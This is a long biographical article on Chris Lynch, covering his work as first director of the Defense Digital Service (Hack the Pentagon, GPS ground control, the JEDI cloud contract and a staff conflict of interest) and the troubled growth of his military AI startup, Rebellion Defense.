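# Chris Lynch: Seattle software founder, first director of the Defense Digital Service, co-founder of Rebellion Defense

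## Software companies in Seattle and the move into government

Chris Lynch is a Seattle software entrepreneur who entered government in 2015 and has worked in military technology since. He was the first director of the Defense Digital Service (DDS), a team of technologists inside the Pentagon, from November 2015 until April 2019, when the Pentagon announced his departure (Doubleday, 2019, *DDS gets new director as Lynch steps down*). His team worked on JEDI, a planned ten-year, $10 billion cloud computing contract that Breaking Defense (2019) called the team's biggest test to date. He then founded Rebellion Defense, a military AI company, with Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis, who appear beside him in Defense One's *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley* (2019). He is now managing partner of Arsenal Collective, a venture fund for weapons makers. His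 career is of interest because he has worked for the Pentagon, sold software to it, and invested in companies that hope to do the same.

He is easily confused with Christopher P. Lynch, a Boston venture capitalist. According to a note distinguishing the two in Defense One's *Meet the Head of the Pentagon’s Agile New Digital Team*, the Boston Lynch co-founded the technology incubator Hack/Reduce and led the first hackathon (a short programming contest) with the Defense Department.

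Little is recorded about Lynch's years in Seattle, and most of it comes from the Pentagon's 2015 statement on his appointment and from trade-press stories about it, which probably drew on a biography that Lynch supplied. These accounts give no dates for any job, though the order of the main ones is clear enough. Lynch worked first at Microsoft, as development manager for a global customer relations management application. He then spent seven years as vice president of product engineering at Daptiv, a business software company, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's digital service team gets a leader*. He also founded North by Nine, which made customer experience management software. ChangePoint bought Daptiv, and ConversIQ bought North by Nine.

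Beyond these, the Pentagon's statement lists only fields: personal health, data analytics for large firms, consumer gifting, gaming platforms, customer insights and engineering services. It doesn't name the companies or show how many there were, how large they grew or how they ended. *Pentagon's 'rebel alliance' chief seeks to boost digital prowess*, a Bloomberg report in the Daily Herald, gives Lynch's age as 40 in 2016, which would put his whole commercial career between roughly the late 1990s and 2015. It seems fairly certain that he had run engineering at an established firm and started several smaller ones, and that nothing in the statement connects any of them with defence.

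### HealthCare.gov and the US Digital Service

Lynch's move into government followed from the failure of HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy private health insurance if their state has no marketplace of its own. It opened in October 2013, and many people could not use it. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Report to Congress* (2016), nobody had installed monitoring across the whole live system, so the people running it struggled to find where errors arose. Different companies had built the components, and many of the errors came from the connections between them. Engineers and product managers from private industry joined the government's staff and contractors for about three months. They recommended a monitoring tool, and the most effective way to fix the connections was to bring programmers from the various companies together in one place to talk. By the end of March 2014,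 eight million people had signed up for insurance, 5.3 million of them through HealthCare.gov.

A contracting failure lay behind the engineering one. *Digital Service Teams* (Mergel, 2017), a study based on interviews with members of such teams and their counterparts in government, reports that federal technology leaders blamed a shortage of in-house technical staff and of contract managers who understood technology. They also blamed outdated ways of running programmes and a budget that was about three-quarters spent on maintaining old systems. Congress's auditors attributed the initial failure to poor contract planning and weak oversight. A few weeks of good engineering could rescue one site but leave most of these problems unsolved.

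The White House nevertheless used the rescue as a model for the US Digital Service (USDS), a team it set up in August 2014 to improve other government services. It put Mikey Dickerson, one of the HealthCare.gov engineers, in charge. Britain had pioneered the idea in 2011. By December 2016 USDS had recruited more than 200 people from the technology industry for limited terms. It ranked possible projects first by how much good they would do for the most people in the greatest need, then by cost-effectiveness, then by whether other agencies could reuse the result.

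The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, provided early evidence on how well this worked. *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016) presented a survey of the managers of 13 projects that USDS had helped. Nine answered, and all were satisfied, six of them very satisfied. But USDS had measured its progress towards only one of its goals. The managers' satisfaction is some evidence of success, but it does not show whether the services improved or what any improvement cost.

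Lynch used HealthCare.gov to recruit Stanford undergraduates, arguing that they would be more useful in Washington than at Facebook. In a talk described by Anthony in *How to Ethically Hack the Government*, he told them that the government had spent $1 billion and only six people could create an account, and joked about whether 12 users would have cost $2 billion. He left out the millions of people who enrolled within six months.

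### The medical records

Lynch started in government with a 45-day posting at USDS, where he worked on transferring medical records from the military to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats former service members. The two departments used different record systems. They had been trying to share data for nearly two decades, with slow progress, according to testimony GAO gave after a review in August 2015. Nextgov's *Pentagon Ready to Certify Health Records Interoperability with VA* (2015) reported that officials had dropped a plan for integrated records in 2013 because of its cost, and that the Pentagon awarded a $9 billion contract for its own new system in 2015.

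Lynch found a much smaller fault, which he described to the Defense News reporter Aaron Mehta on leaving the Pentagon in 2019. He said the system for treatment records stored its data in a product that was never meant to be a database, because of some government purchasing requirement. Military doctors could scan paper documents into the system in a file format that VA would never support. In the version Lynch gave at Stanford, the system could handle only PDF files, and doctors were submitting JPEG images and other formats. In both versions, doctors had scanned pages that VA could not see.

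Lynch told Mehta that such a fault can sometimes be fixed in weeks or days, even though its consequences have lasted for years. The faults had gone unfixed partly because the people who caused them could not see them. A doctor who scanned a document had no sign that anything was wrong. The loss came to light only later in treatment, when someone went looking for the page, and by then it was hard to trace to a setting in another department's software. The database had been chosen through procurement, so an engineer who disliked it would have had to reopen a purchasing decision. Slow releases may also have contributed. Augusta University's *At a Place Called Tatooine* (2019), a magazine feature on a DDS branch office in Georgia, credits the team with cutting the time to transfer a veteran's records from three months to one day, and the interval between system updates from 18 months to two weeks.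 If the second figure refers to the records system, as it seems to, even a known fault with a two-day repair could have waited a year and a half for the next release.

Both detailed accounts of the fault are Lynch's own, and the figures for the improvement appear in a friendly feature based on interviews with DDS staff. USDS's 2016 report to Congress has chapters on two Defense Department projects, the travel booking system and Hack the Pentagon (a scheme that paid outside hackers for finding security flaws), but none on treatment records. The fault is entirely plausible, and FedScoop separately reported that the Pentagon's digital team had quickly gone to work on health records. The size of the benefit is less certain. Lynch's claim to the Stanford students, "In just 45 days, I changed a family's life," is about one family.

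Lynch told Mehta that people without technical knowledge had made highly technical decisions and the mission had suffered, a problem he said DDS ran into on basically every project. He wanted highly technical people to join the work of national defence and help make the decisions. The records case partly supports him, since an engineer involved in buying the system would probably have objected to the database. But Lynch also blamed incentives inside the Pentagon, which in his view drove the wrong behaviour whatever officials said. An engineer who arrives for 45 days can repair the file format without changing the purchasing rule.

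### The founding of the Defense Digital Service

Ash Carter, the defense secretary, announced DDS and named Lynch its director on 18 November 2015, in a speech to students at George Washington University. In *Carter Details Force of the Future Initiatives*, written for the Pentagon's news service, Garamone (2015) reported that the speech was about Force of the Future, Carter's programme for attracting talented people to the department. Lynch was in the audience. Carter said that it was Lynch's first day in the job and that he had flown in from the West Coast the day before.

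Accounts differ slightly on whose idea DDS was. DDS staff told Augusta University's magazine that Lynch had pitched Carter a "SWAT team of nerds", expecting a poor reception, and that Carter had agreed to pay for it. But Carter had announced in April 2015 that the department would create a team of this kind, and the White House was by then asking agencies across the government to set up their own. Although the general idea was already circulating, Lynch may well have persuaded Carter on the team's shape or on who should run it.

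Carter planned for technologists to come for a set period or a single project and then leave. DDS called this a tour of duty. Lynch said in June 2016 that recruits would take leave or a sabbatical from their employers to join (Garamone, 2016, *Defense Digital Service Chief Brings Private-Sector Expertise to Job*). Breaking Defense reported that tours lasted six to 24 months. Pentagon auditors later described two-year contracts that could run for two more years.

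The short term was partly an answer to pay. Federal salaries for such recruits stopped at $160,300, when a security specialist with scarce skills could earn $200,000 to $250,000 in industry. Few engineers would accept that gap for a career, but some would for a year or two. The best known of the early recruits was Matt Cutts, who had spent 15 years at Google and led its work against web spam; he came on leave from the company and took a pay cut. (On his first day the staff had to hurry to find him a computer.)

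DDS was small, though the 2015 announcements did not include a headcount. Its first branch office opened in temporary rooms in Augusta, Georgia, in October 2018. A permanent space with room for about 80 people, many of them soldiers on loan from the Army, followed in July 2019, after Lynch had left. The teams included engineers, designers, product managers and what DDS called bureaucracy hackers, who knew the rules on policy and purchasing. Soldiers worked out of uniform so that those of lower rank could disagree with their superiors.

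### Access, waivers and the choice of projects

The design relied on the director's position in the hierarchy as well as on talent. Lynch reported directly to Carter, following a USDS policy that the leader of each agency's digital team should answer to the agency's head or deputy head. An ordinary software team in the Pentagon would have had several layers of management above it, any of which could delay a project.

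In 2016 Lynch spoke of his team's "special superpowers". DDS's formal powers are set out in its charter, the Department of Defense's *Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), which Carter approved in January 2017. The published text is an imperfect guide to the rules Lynch worked under, because it includes changes made in December 2019, after his time, including to the reporting line and the handling of refusals. Under that text, the director chooses the staff and, after consultation, the projects. Other offices must give the team access to their systems, contracts and code, within the limits of security and law. The director may also request a waiver of any Pentagon policy that affects the team's work. The office that owns the policy has four business days to answer, a deadline that mattered because such a request might otherwise sit unanswered. If the office refuses, it must send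 its reasons to the secretary or the deputy secretary, who decides.

These powers had drawbacks, and GAO identified one early. By law, each agency's chief information officer is responsible for its information technology, but the digital team worked on that technology while reporting to someone else. GAO examined four agencies in 2016, including Defense. Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) reported that only Homeland Security had defined how its digital team and chief information officer should work together. Under the Pentagon's later charter, the chief information officer gives DDS technical advice when the director asks for it.

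The waivers caused more serious trouble. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024) followed a complaint to the Pentagon's hotline. The auditors found that between 2017 and 2020 two former directors had signed a total of three waivers for themselves, without the consent of the offices whose policies they were waiving. The waivers were used to keep sensitive but unclassified information on cloud and collaboration tools that the Pentagon had not authorised for it. DDS's lawyer told the auditors that the first director's waiver had set the precedent. The auditors do not name the directors, but the first was Lynch. They found that the practice had raised the risk of a compromise, recommended that the Pentagon check whether one had occurred, and put much of the blame on the secretary's office for failing to supervise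 the team. That seems fair, because Carter had wanted people who were impatient with the rules and the secretary's office had given them a way round those rules.

Under its charter, DDS was to choose projects for their "project impact", meaning that they should fit the department's priorities, be widely useful there, and save money or time or improve performance. The auditors found that in practice DDS asked whether a proposal addressed a critical gap that endangered lives, whether it would radically change the systems that protect troops and equipment, and whether the team had the skills. Most proposals were requests from elsewhere in the Pentagon. Lynch told Mehta that he was proudest of a culture organised around killing bad project ideas, and that nobody at DDS had ever worked on "somebody's stupid dashboard product". The test DDS used in practice was stricter than the one at USDS because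 it required a danger to life, although it is hard to see how the travel booking system, one of the team's first projects, met it.

The auditors counted 92 engagements between November 2015 and July 2021, or about 16 a year. Some were projects lasting months and others were quick fixes or advice. Usually the team built a prototype and handed it to the office that had requested it, which then had to pay for and maintain it. To learn whether the work had succeeded, the auditors sampled ten engagements, the earliest from September 2017. They found that five had met their purpose, but they could not tell whether the other five had, because DDS had not kept adequate records of what it was asked to do, what it did or what resulted. Short tours made this worse, because in some of these cases the project managers had already gone back to industry, and a former director could recall only a limited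 amount.

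## The Defense Digital Service, 2015 to 2019

As he was leaving DDS in 2019, Lynch told Breaking Defense that the team had first learned to make a very small purchase, for Hack the Pentagon, and had then taken on larger projects one at a time until it could attempt JEDI. Hack the Pentagon, a hacking contest that cost $150,000, was a success. Before JEDI, the team also worked on control software for GPS satellites, a programme that eventually cost more than $6 billion. The Pentagon cancelled both the GPS programme and JEDI after Lynch had left.

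### Hack the Pentagon

In 2015 the Pentagon was spending billions of dollars a year on information security, but an outsider who found a security flaw in one of its websites had no safe way to report it, because anyone who probed a site without permission risked prosecution. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter had solved this problem with bug bounties, programs that let outsiders look for flaws under agreed rules and pay them for each one they report. No federal agency had tried one. DDS won approval for a bounty in January 2016, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, and in March signed a contract with HackerOne, a company that ran bounties for Yahoo and Twitter.

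The contest ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. Federal News Network reported that it covered five of the department's largest public websites, including Defense.gov. Hackers registered with HackerOne, which hired another firm to check their backgrounds. They then had legal permission to attack only the listed sites, and DDS had a plan for stopping anyone who attacked others. HackerOne sorted the reports and paid for those that qualified, and a repair team was ready to fix flaws as they were reported. DDS also had to settle with the Pentagon's lawyers whether government employees could collect bounties. Using a private company also calmed hackers who suspected the Pentagon of compiling a database of them.

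The Department of Defense counted 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid, previously unreported flaws. About half of the $150,000 went to the hackers. Of the 252 people who sent at least one report, 117 received payments of $100 to $15,000, according to Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*. The Pentagon fixed all 138 flaws.

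This works out at just under $1,100 a flaw. The Pentagon estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. That comparison slightly understates the cost of the bounty, because the $150,000 contract price presumably left out the time of DDS staff, lawyers and the people who made the repairs. But the bounty was almost certainly cheap, because the government paid only for results, and more than half of the hackers who reported something received nothing.

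The 138 flaws show that the Pentagon's earlier penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, had missed a good deal, but not how many flaws remained. The count depends on how many people look, for how long and for how much money, so a later contest could easily find more flaws on a safer site. It also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a serious one. The number of duplicate reports would be more useful, because if hackers working separately keep finding the same flaws, they have probably found most of the easy ones. Federal News Network reported that many of the 1,189 reports were duplicates, but estimating how many flaws remained would require the figures for each site. The contest also covered public websites, not the networks that run weapons.

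In June 2016 Carter announced that the bounties would continue, and contests for the Army, the Air Force and the Marines followed. He also asked DDS for a permanent policy stating that people who report flaws in Pentagon systems are acting legally. The policy may have mattered more than the prize money, because the first contest had protected only registered hackers, on five sites, for less than a month.

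By the time Lynch left, the programme had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to DDS figures in Government Executive's *Pentagon’s Digital Guru Chris Lynch to Depart*. Breaking Defense reported over 5,000 verified flaws and tens of millions of dollars in contracts for the crowdsourcing firms. The larger figure may include unpaid or unverified reports. The armed services had clearly adopted the idea, which is better evidence of success than the number of flaws found.

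### Ground control for GPS

GPS satellites depend on ground software that sends them commands and monitors their condition. The Air Force had hired Raytheon to build a replacement called the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), and by Lynch's account the programme was not going well when DDS arrived. His team worked with the Air Force and a contractor on automation and on using commercial cloud computers to install and run new versions of the software.

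DDS called this DevOps at the time. On a traditional military programme, engineers may write code for months before anyone puts the parts together and tests them. Faults then appear late and in large numbers, and are hard to trace. Under DevOps, every small change triggers an automatic process that builds the software, installs it on a test machine and checks it, so engineers can learn of their mistakes the same day. Rented cloud computers help because a team can create a fresh test machine in minutes instead of waiting for hardware.

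Lynch gave Mehta no figures for how much faster any of this made OCX. He said the Air Force afterwards became so keen on DevOps that it wanted to use it on everything, and asked DDS about another struggling programme, the software for its air operations centres. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that writes its own software, came out of that request. Lynch also credited people in the Air Force and on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, for their work on it. OCX may well have helped to persuade the Air Force to adopt DevOps. But Lynch's evidence is mainly that the Air Force's interest followed the work on OCX, and DevOps was by then common practice in the software industry, so the Air Force could have picked it up elsewhere.

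The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026, after it had cost about $6.27 billion. The Space Force, which had taken over GPS, had accepted the system from Raytheon in July 2025 after several years of factory testing, with some defects still to fix. It then tested OCX together with the satellites, the other ground systems and users' equipment. Those tests revealed problems across so many functions that switching to OCX would have put the existing GPS service at risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The old control system, which Lockheed Martin manages, will stay in use, as Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026) reported.

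DDS had only a small part in OCX, and the cancellation came seven years after Lynch left, so it would be unfair to blame DDS for it. The outcome supports his general view. While OCX was running late, the Space Force spent ten years improving the old system in small steps, and that approach prevailed. Tom Ainsworth, the acting head of acquisition, also concluded that the service should deliver software in increments rather than all at once. But the case also shows a limit to what a visiting team can do. DDS could automate how engineers built and tested OCX, but the Air Force was still committed to replacing the whole control system, and the most serious problems emerged only when engineers integrated the finished product with the rest of GPS.

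### JEDI and the case for one supplier

JEDI began when Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, complained that the Pentagon's systems were unevenly secured and could not share information. By May 2018, Pentagon offices had bought more than 500 cloud services, and each office managed and secured its own. The fullest account of what followed is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), for which investigators conducted more than 80 interviews.

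In September 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, told Lynch to acquire a cloud that could hold unclassified, secret and top secret data. Lynch joined the project's steering group and formed a market research team that met with eight companies. In January 2018 Shanahan gave the purchase to a new programme office, with Lynch as an adviser, but Lynch still had considerable influence. Robert Daigle, the Pentagon's head of cost assessment, told the investigators that officials made the key decisions in separate meetings with Shanahan, which Lynch, his deputy and DDS's lawyer usually attended. In October 2018 the lawyer took over the programme office.

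The most disputed decision was to give the whole contract to one company. DDS argued that an organisation with few cloud engineers would probably secure one cloud better than several, because each supplier has its own tools for controlling who can see what, and staff who misunderstand them can expose data. The CIA had followed this reasoning when it bought its first cloud from a single supplier in 2013, and a DDS official told the investigators that the Pentagon's workforce had the same weakness. In March 2019 the CIA announced that its next contract would use several suppliers. The official said the CIA had by then acquired the skills to manage them.

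Cost was another argument for using a single supplier. Federal rules favour splitting a large contract of this type among several companies, which then compete for each order. The contracting officer estimated that this would cost the government about $128,000 an order in administration, compared with $2,600 with a single supplier. Over the 4,032 orders she expected in ten years, the difference would be about $505 million, or 5% of the contract's maximum value. She also expected prices to be higher with several suppliers, because each would have to build expensive classified facilities and would charge more if it could not count on winning enough orders to pay for them.

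The programme office scored the options against eight objectives. The single-supplier option met seven and the option with several suppliers met three, a surprisingly wide gap given that the plans differed mainly in the number of companies. The preferred plan left 10% of applications in the Pentagon's own data centres and sent another 10% to at least one other provider, so it was not quite a single cloud. Its initial term was two years, so it did not bind the Pentagon for a decade. The argument about staff skills seems the strongest of these, but it supports only starting with one supplier, and it gets weaker each year as the staff learn.

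It isn't clear who made the decision. Daigle said Shanahan did, in February or March 2018. Shanahan said he had favoured a single supplier but could not recall making the decision. The contracting officer said it was Ellen Lord, the head of acquisition. Lynch helped shape the plan and defended it in public, but he did not have the authority to approve it.

Oracle protested to the GAO in August 2018, arguing that a single award was unlawful, that the terms restricted competition and that the Pentagon had ignored conflicts of interest. IBM made similar complaints in October. Congressmen Steve Womack and Tom Cole then asked the inspector general to investigate, concerned that the Pentagon had written some requirements to suit one company. Most people took that company to be Amazon. The GAO rejected Oracle's protest and dismissed IBM's because Oracle had by then gone to court. Oracle lost in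 court in July 2019. It had admitted that it could not meet one minimum requirement, so the court held that its exclusion was fair even if the process was flawed.

### The conflict of interest inside DDS

The most damaging allegation concerned one of Lynch's staff. Deap Ubhi had worked for Amazon's cloud business until January 2016 and joined DDS that August. In September 2017 Lynch chose him for the cloud research team because of his reputation as a product manager and his experience starting companies. Nine days later Ubhi reopened talks with his former boss at Amazon about a job. On 3 October he promised to return to Amazon. His draft statement of the problem the new cloud should solve has the same date. He then attended the team's meetings with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and formally accepted Amazon's offer on 27 October.

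Ubhi then withdrew from the project, but gave a false reason. He told DDS's lawyer and a Pentagon ethics lawyer that Amazon might buy his restaurant booking company, Tablehero. Amazon had turned Tablehero down the previous December. Lynch had Ubhi's access to the project's files removed the same day, and later told the investigators that Ubhi had lied to him about why he left.

The contracting officer cleared Ubhi in July 2018 based on this story. The truth emerged only because Oracle's lawsuit put his withdrawal letter on the record. Amazon then told the Pentagon in a February 2019 letter that it had never offered to buy the company. The contracting officer looked again and still found no effect on the contract. The inspector general agreed but found that Ubhi had lied three times and broken ethics rules. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

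The investigators had good reasons to think Ubhi had little effect on the contract. He left before the Pentagon had a strategy or a list of requirements, he supervised nobody, and a colleague rewrote his draft from scratch. The contract eventually went to Microsoft, which suggests he had not fixed it for Amazon. But he had attended meetings where the steering group debated whether to use one supplier or several, and no witness could remember what he said. Much of the evidence that his work was unimportant came from DDS colleagues, who had an interest in saying so, and Ubhi refused to be interviewed.

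As a precaution, DDS's lawyer briefed new staff on ethics, and in June 2017 the team required everyone to review their investments with her. These checks relied on people telling the truth. Short tours of duty made conflicts of interest a particular risk at DDS, because recruits came from companies that might want to sell to the Pentagon and most would soon be looking for a job at one.

Some critics thought the inspector general was too lenient. The watchdog group POGO complained in *IG Report Shows Just How Problematic the JEDI Contract Process Has Been* that he had not adequately dealt with Ubhi's conduct or with the Pentagon's accidental release of confidential Microsoft information to Amazon. In *New allegations regarding DoD OIG JEDI review* (2021), Senator Grassley's staff found it odd that he could find misconduct by officials but no harm to the contracting process. Those two findings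 are compatible, but they understandably did not reassure the losing bidders.

### The award and Lynch's defence

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on 25 October 2019, six months after Lynch left. Amazon sued in December, alleging serious errors in the scoring and improper pressure from President Trump, who had often criticised its founder, Jeff Bezos. The officials who chose Microsoft told the inspector general's investigators that they had felt no pressure, and Lynch also said that the White House had no influence on the team. The inspector general could not fully settle the matter, because Pentagon lawyers instructed several witnesses not to answer questions about their contacts with the White House. In February 2020 a court halted work on the contract after concluding that Amazon would probably show that the Pentagon had made a mistake in judging one part of Microsoft's bid.

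The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. In December 2022 it gave the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a ceiling of $9 billion. The four companies compete for individual orders, an arrangement JEDI's planners had rejected.

Lynch defended JEDI to Breaking Defense in the spring of 2019, while Amazon and Microsoft were still competing for the contract. "I would never have changed a single thing about how we did JEDI," he said. He argued that the Pentagon should not choose its projects out of fear of a backlash, and that people were upset about JEDI because it mattered. He said JEDI was meant to give forces in the field the computing power to make life-or-death decisions, with small servers on ships, in vehicles and in soldiers' backpacks.

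He was largely right about the law. The GAO, a federal court and the inspector general all examined the plan for a single supplier or the complaints about it, and none of them stopped it. His defence holds up poorly as a judgement about how to get the military a cloud. Awarding everything to one company gives the others a strong reason to fight the contract, and a ceiling of $10 billion makes years of litigation worth paying for. The planners considered the cost of competing each order but seem to have given less weight to the effects of delay. The Pentagon had to start again nearly four years after Shanahan's memo.

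Some of this was beyond Lynch's control. He could not have foreseen the scoring error, and losing bidders can sue even when a contract has several winners. He also could not do anything about the president's quarrel with Bezos, though it was public before the Pentagon invited bids in July 2018. His statement that he would change nothing is harder to excuse, because Amazon had by then told the Pentagon that Ubhi's story was false, and Lynch had put Ubhi on the team.

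### Field projects, departure and the later DDS

Lynch said DDS had worked mostly on business systems at first, but by 2019 it had sent civilian programmers to Afghanistan and Iraq and built an electronic jammer to protect troops from drones. It staffed some of this work through a program called Jyn, which found soldiers and sailors with technical skills that their units were not using. One new Navy ensign went from doing push-ups while waiting for a security clearance to working on the drone project. These may have been the team's most useful projects, but the public evidence for them is thin and comes mainly from DDS.

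Lynch left in April 2019, when DDS had about 50 civilians and 20 people in uniform. Shanahan, by then acting defense secretary, chose Brett Goldstein to succeed him. Goldstein had been Chicago's chief data officer, had co-founded a venture capital firm and was advising the Navy on cybersecurity. Lynch told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately never worried about how long DDS would last, because it ought to earn its survival every day. Natalie Vanatta, an Army officer at West Point's cyber institute, admired the team but wanted the military to build its methods into the whole workforce, an effort that could not depend on everyone being as "cool" as Lynch.

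In February 2022, after Lynch had left, the Pentagon placed DDS under a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the DDS director began reporting to that office's head instead of directly to the defense secretary. Even after that change, the DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2024, DDS was still using software and cloud services that broke the Pentagon's security rules, as it had since 2015. In April 2025 Politico reported that nearly all of the remaining staff were resigning, which would effectively close the team.

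## Rebellion Defense, 2019 to 2023

Lynch left the Pentagon in April 2019 and later that year was running Rebellion Defense, a company that hoped to sell software to the Pentagon. He co-founded it with Nicole Camarillo, formerly chief strategist at US Army Cyber Command, and Oliver Lewis, formerly deputy director of the Government Digital Service, Britain's forerunner of USDS. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2021. By the end of 2023, Lynch had left, the British business had closed, and the staff had shrunk from about 300 to about 100.

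### Building first and selling afterwards

Rebellion's founders planned to develop software with investors' money and then sell the finished products to the military. Lynch told Defense One in 2019 that the company would pay for all its own products and would therefore choose what to build. Most military software is developed at the government's expense. A Pentagon office writes down what it wants, companies bid, and the winner builds it, risking little of its own money and usually earning a modest profit.

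Selling a product is attractive because software costs far more to write than to copy. A contractor that writes programs to order has to write a new one each time it wants to be paid, while a company that owns its product can sell it to the Army, the Air Force and the British at little extra cost. The company also doesn't have to wait for an official to draw up a requirement. The military can see the product working before paying for it, and investors bear the loss if it is bad. This approach also left technical decisions to technical people, as Lynch had wanted at the Pentagon. He expected to show results in a month or two, when the department was used to waiting years.

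Delay is dangerous for a company selling to the Pentagon because it has to pay its engineers every month, whatever the customer is doing. Lynch said that a commercial customer can pay by credit card on the first day, but that selling to the Pentagon requires mastering the federal purchasing rules, the department's own rules and the special agreements that avoid some of both. Even an officer who likes a product generally can't buy it unless the budget already has money for that purpose. Lynch's answer was "patient capital", and he cited SpaceX as a company that had taken a longer view.

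The founders also chose not to make "dual-use" products, which many military startups sell to ordinary businesses as well as to the armed forces. In Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation*, Lynch said he and his co-founders did not understand why anyone expected them to. He called it "chickenshit" for venture firms to profess an interest in defence and not invest in it. But Joseph Malchow, a founding partner of the investment group Hanover, said companies made for the Pentagon never work. He was quoted in Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup*, an investigation by Jonathan Guyer published in December 2022. Malchow's claim is too sweeping, given how large Anduril, another military startup, had become by then. Still, commercial customers would have given Rebellion some income while the Pentagon decided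 whether to buy its products.

### The backers and the 2021 round

The venture firms Venrock and Innovation Endeavors led the first investment. Founders Fund, the firm of Peter Thiel and Sean Parker, also took part. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested and joined the board, as the media heir James Murdoch did later. In 2021 the company raised more than $150 million at a valuation of $1.15 billion. According to Lynch, some of the firms that backed it had never invested in a startup that served only the military.

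Investors paid $150 million for a stake in Rebellion at a valuation of $1.15 billion. If that valuation included the new money, as such figures usually do, they bought about 13% of the company. They were paying for sales they expected later. Contracting experts told Vox that a company would eventually need about $100 million of government work to justify that valuation.

Rebellion used the money to hire quickly, growing from roughly 160 people in 2021 to about 300 in September 2022. That month its head of sales, Greg Muhlner, said in an interview that the company was investing more than $200 million in products (excerpted in Thropp, 2022, *Q&A with Greg Muhlner, VP of Sales and Customer Engagement*). If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, which is a guess, 300 people would have cost $75 million a year and used up the 2021 round in two years, so the company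 needed a large customer fairly soon.

### Nova and Iris

Nova, a cybersecurity product, imitates attacks on a customer's own network and reports the weaknesses it finds. Penetration testers typically work for a few weeks and leave, while software can repeat its attacks every day and catch a hole that somebody opened by changing a setting the night before. But a program that replays known techniques is less likely to come up with a new one than curious outsiders like the hackers in Hack the Pentagon. Three former employees told Vox that Nova worked. The Naval Postgraduate School, Special Operations Command and the Air Force had bought licences.

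Iris, the more ambitious product, was meant to combine data from many sensors so that an operator could see what was moving, which objects were dangerous and how to respond. In later releases Rebellion Defense described it as software for tracking thousands of potential threats, predicting what they would do and planning against them. A version called Iris Extract prepared raw data for analysis.

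Lynch told Nextgov that artificial intelligence and machine learning were at the core of everything the company did. But one former engineer told Vox that Rebellion didn't really have any AI products, and another former employee said it did some AI, none of it valuable. A spokesperson called the technology "proven". Nova could do much of its job by running scripted attacks, without machine learning. Iris had more need for machine learning, which is the usual way to recognise a ship or a drone in sensor data. The AI label therefore fitted Iris better than Nova, although Nova was the product that former employees agreed was working.

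### Small contracts and free trials

An early pitch to investors described Rebellion as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'". Google had left Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after its employees protested. In early 2021 Rebellion won a $700,000 Maven subcontract to analyse captured enemy material such as data from mobile phones. It promised to spend around $4 million, five or six times what it would earn, hoping to sell the resulting product across the government.

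This work followed the company's business plan on a small scale, and it went badly. Former employees told Vox that the developers were frustrated by the subcontract's terms and by the amount of data they could use, and that Rebellion decided to stop the work. The company would not comment on specific contracts. A small subcontractor has little power to demand better access, no matter how much of its own money it spends.

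Other contracts were of similar size. Rebellion had a $650,000 contract to colour satellite images so that AI could label them more easily. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center paid $600,000 for similar work, but a former senior official said the experiment failed and the Pentagon ended it. Rebellion disputed that account without giving details. Its share of a contract to modernise surveillance systems for Special Operations Command was $633,600. Vox found that Rebellion had about $5.5 million in public US military contracts for 2022, compared with roughly $16 million for BigBear, an AI company with similar funding, and about $105 million for Two Six Technologies. Two former employees said the military was not using any Rebellion product in the field, which the company also disputed.

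Forbes investigated the company late in 2023. According to Best of AI's *How Rebellion Defense, the $1 billion military AI startup*, a summary of the Forbes article, Nova failed to find wide adoption, and many of Rebellion's contracts with agencies were free trials that the agencies eventually discontinued. Free trials are common in commercial software, where a satisfied user can start paying the next day, but a satisfied user at the Pentagon may have to wait for a budget while the supplier pays for the trial. Some of the agencies may also not have liked the product enough. Nova did not receive provisional authorisation to test the Defense Department's more sensitive unclassified networks until January 2024, after Lynch had left, so for most of its life it probably had a narrower market than investors imagined.

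### Two sets of figures

The most quoted number from the Forbes investigation is $7.2 million in publicly listed contracts. Best of AI gives this as the total for 2023, while another summary, *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, gives it as the total for 2022 and 2023 combined. Vox counted $5.5 million for 2022. If Forbes and Vox counted in the same way, public contracts grew by about 30% in 2023 by the first reading, or fell to $1.7 million by the second.

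The company's own account was much more positive. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2023) reported in November that Rebellion Defense's annual contract value had risen by 50% that year. A month later the company announced a 50% increase in "annual revenue", which is a different measure.

Suppose an agency signs a three-year licence worth $6 million and commits $1 million at the start. The total contract value is $6 million and the annual contract value is $2 million, but a public spending database may show only $1 million. Revenue for the year depends on how much of the service the company has delivered by the end of it. Public lists also omit classified work and sales to foreign governments, and they can miss subcontracts, which made up a good part of Rebellion's known business.

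Slow public sales and fast reported growth can therefore both be real. But the growth rate is hard to interpret without the starting figure, and Rebellion declined to disclose the full extent of its government deals. If it started from something like the $5.5 million of public contracts, a 50% rise would have added less than $3 million. Insiders told Forbes that its contracts in 2023 were worth about $20 million in total, still far below the $100 million of work that the valuation seemed to require.

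### Officials, investors and the company

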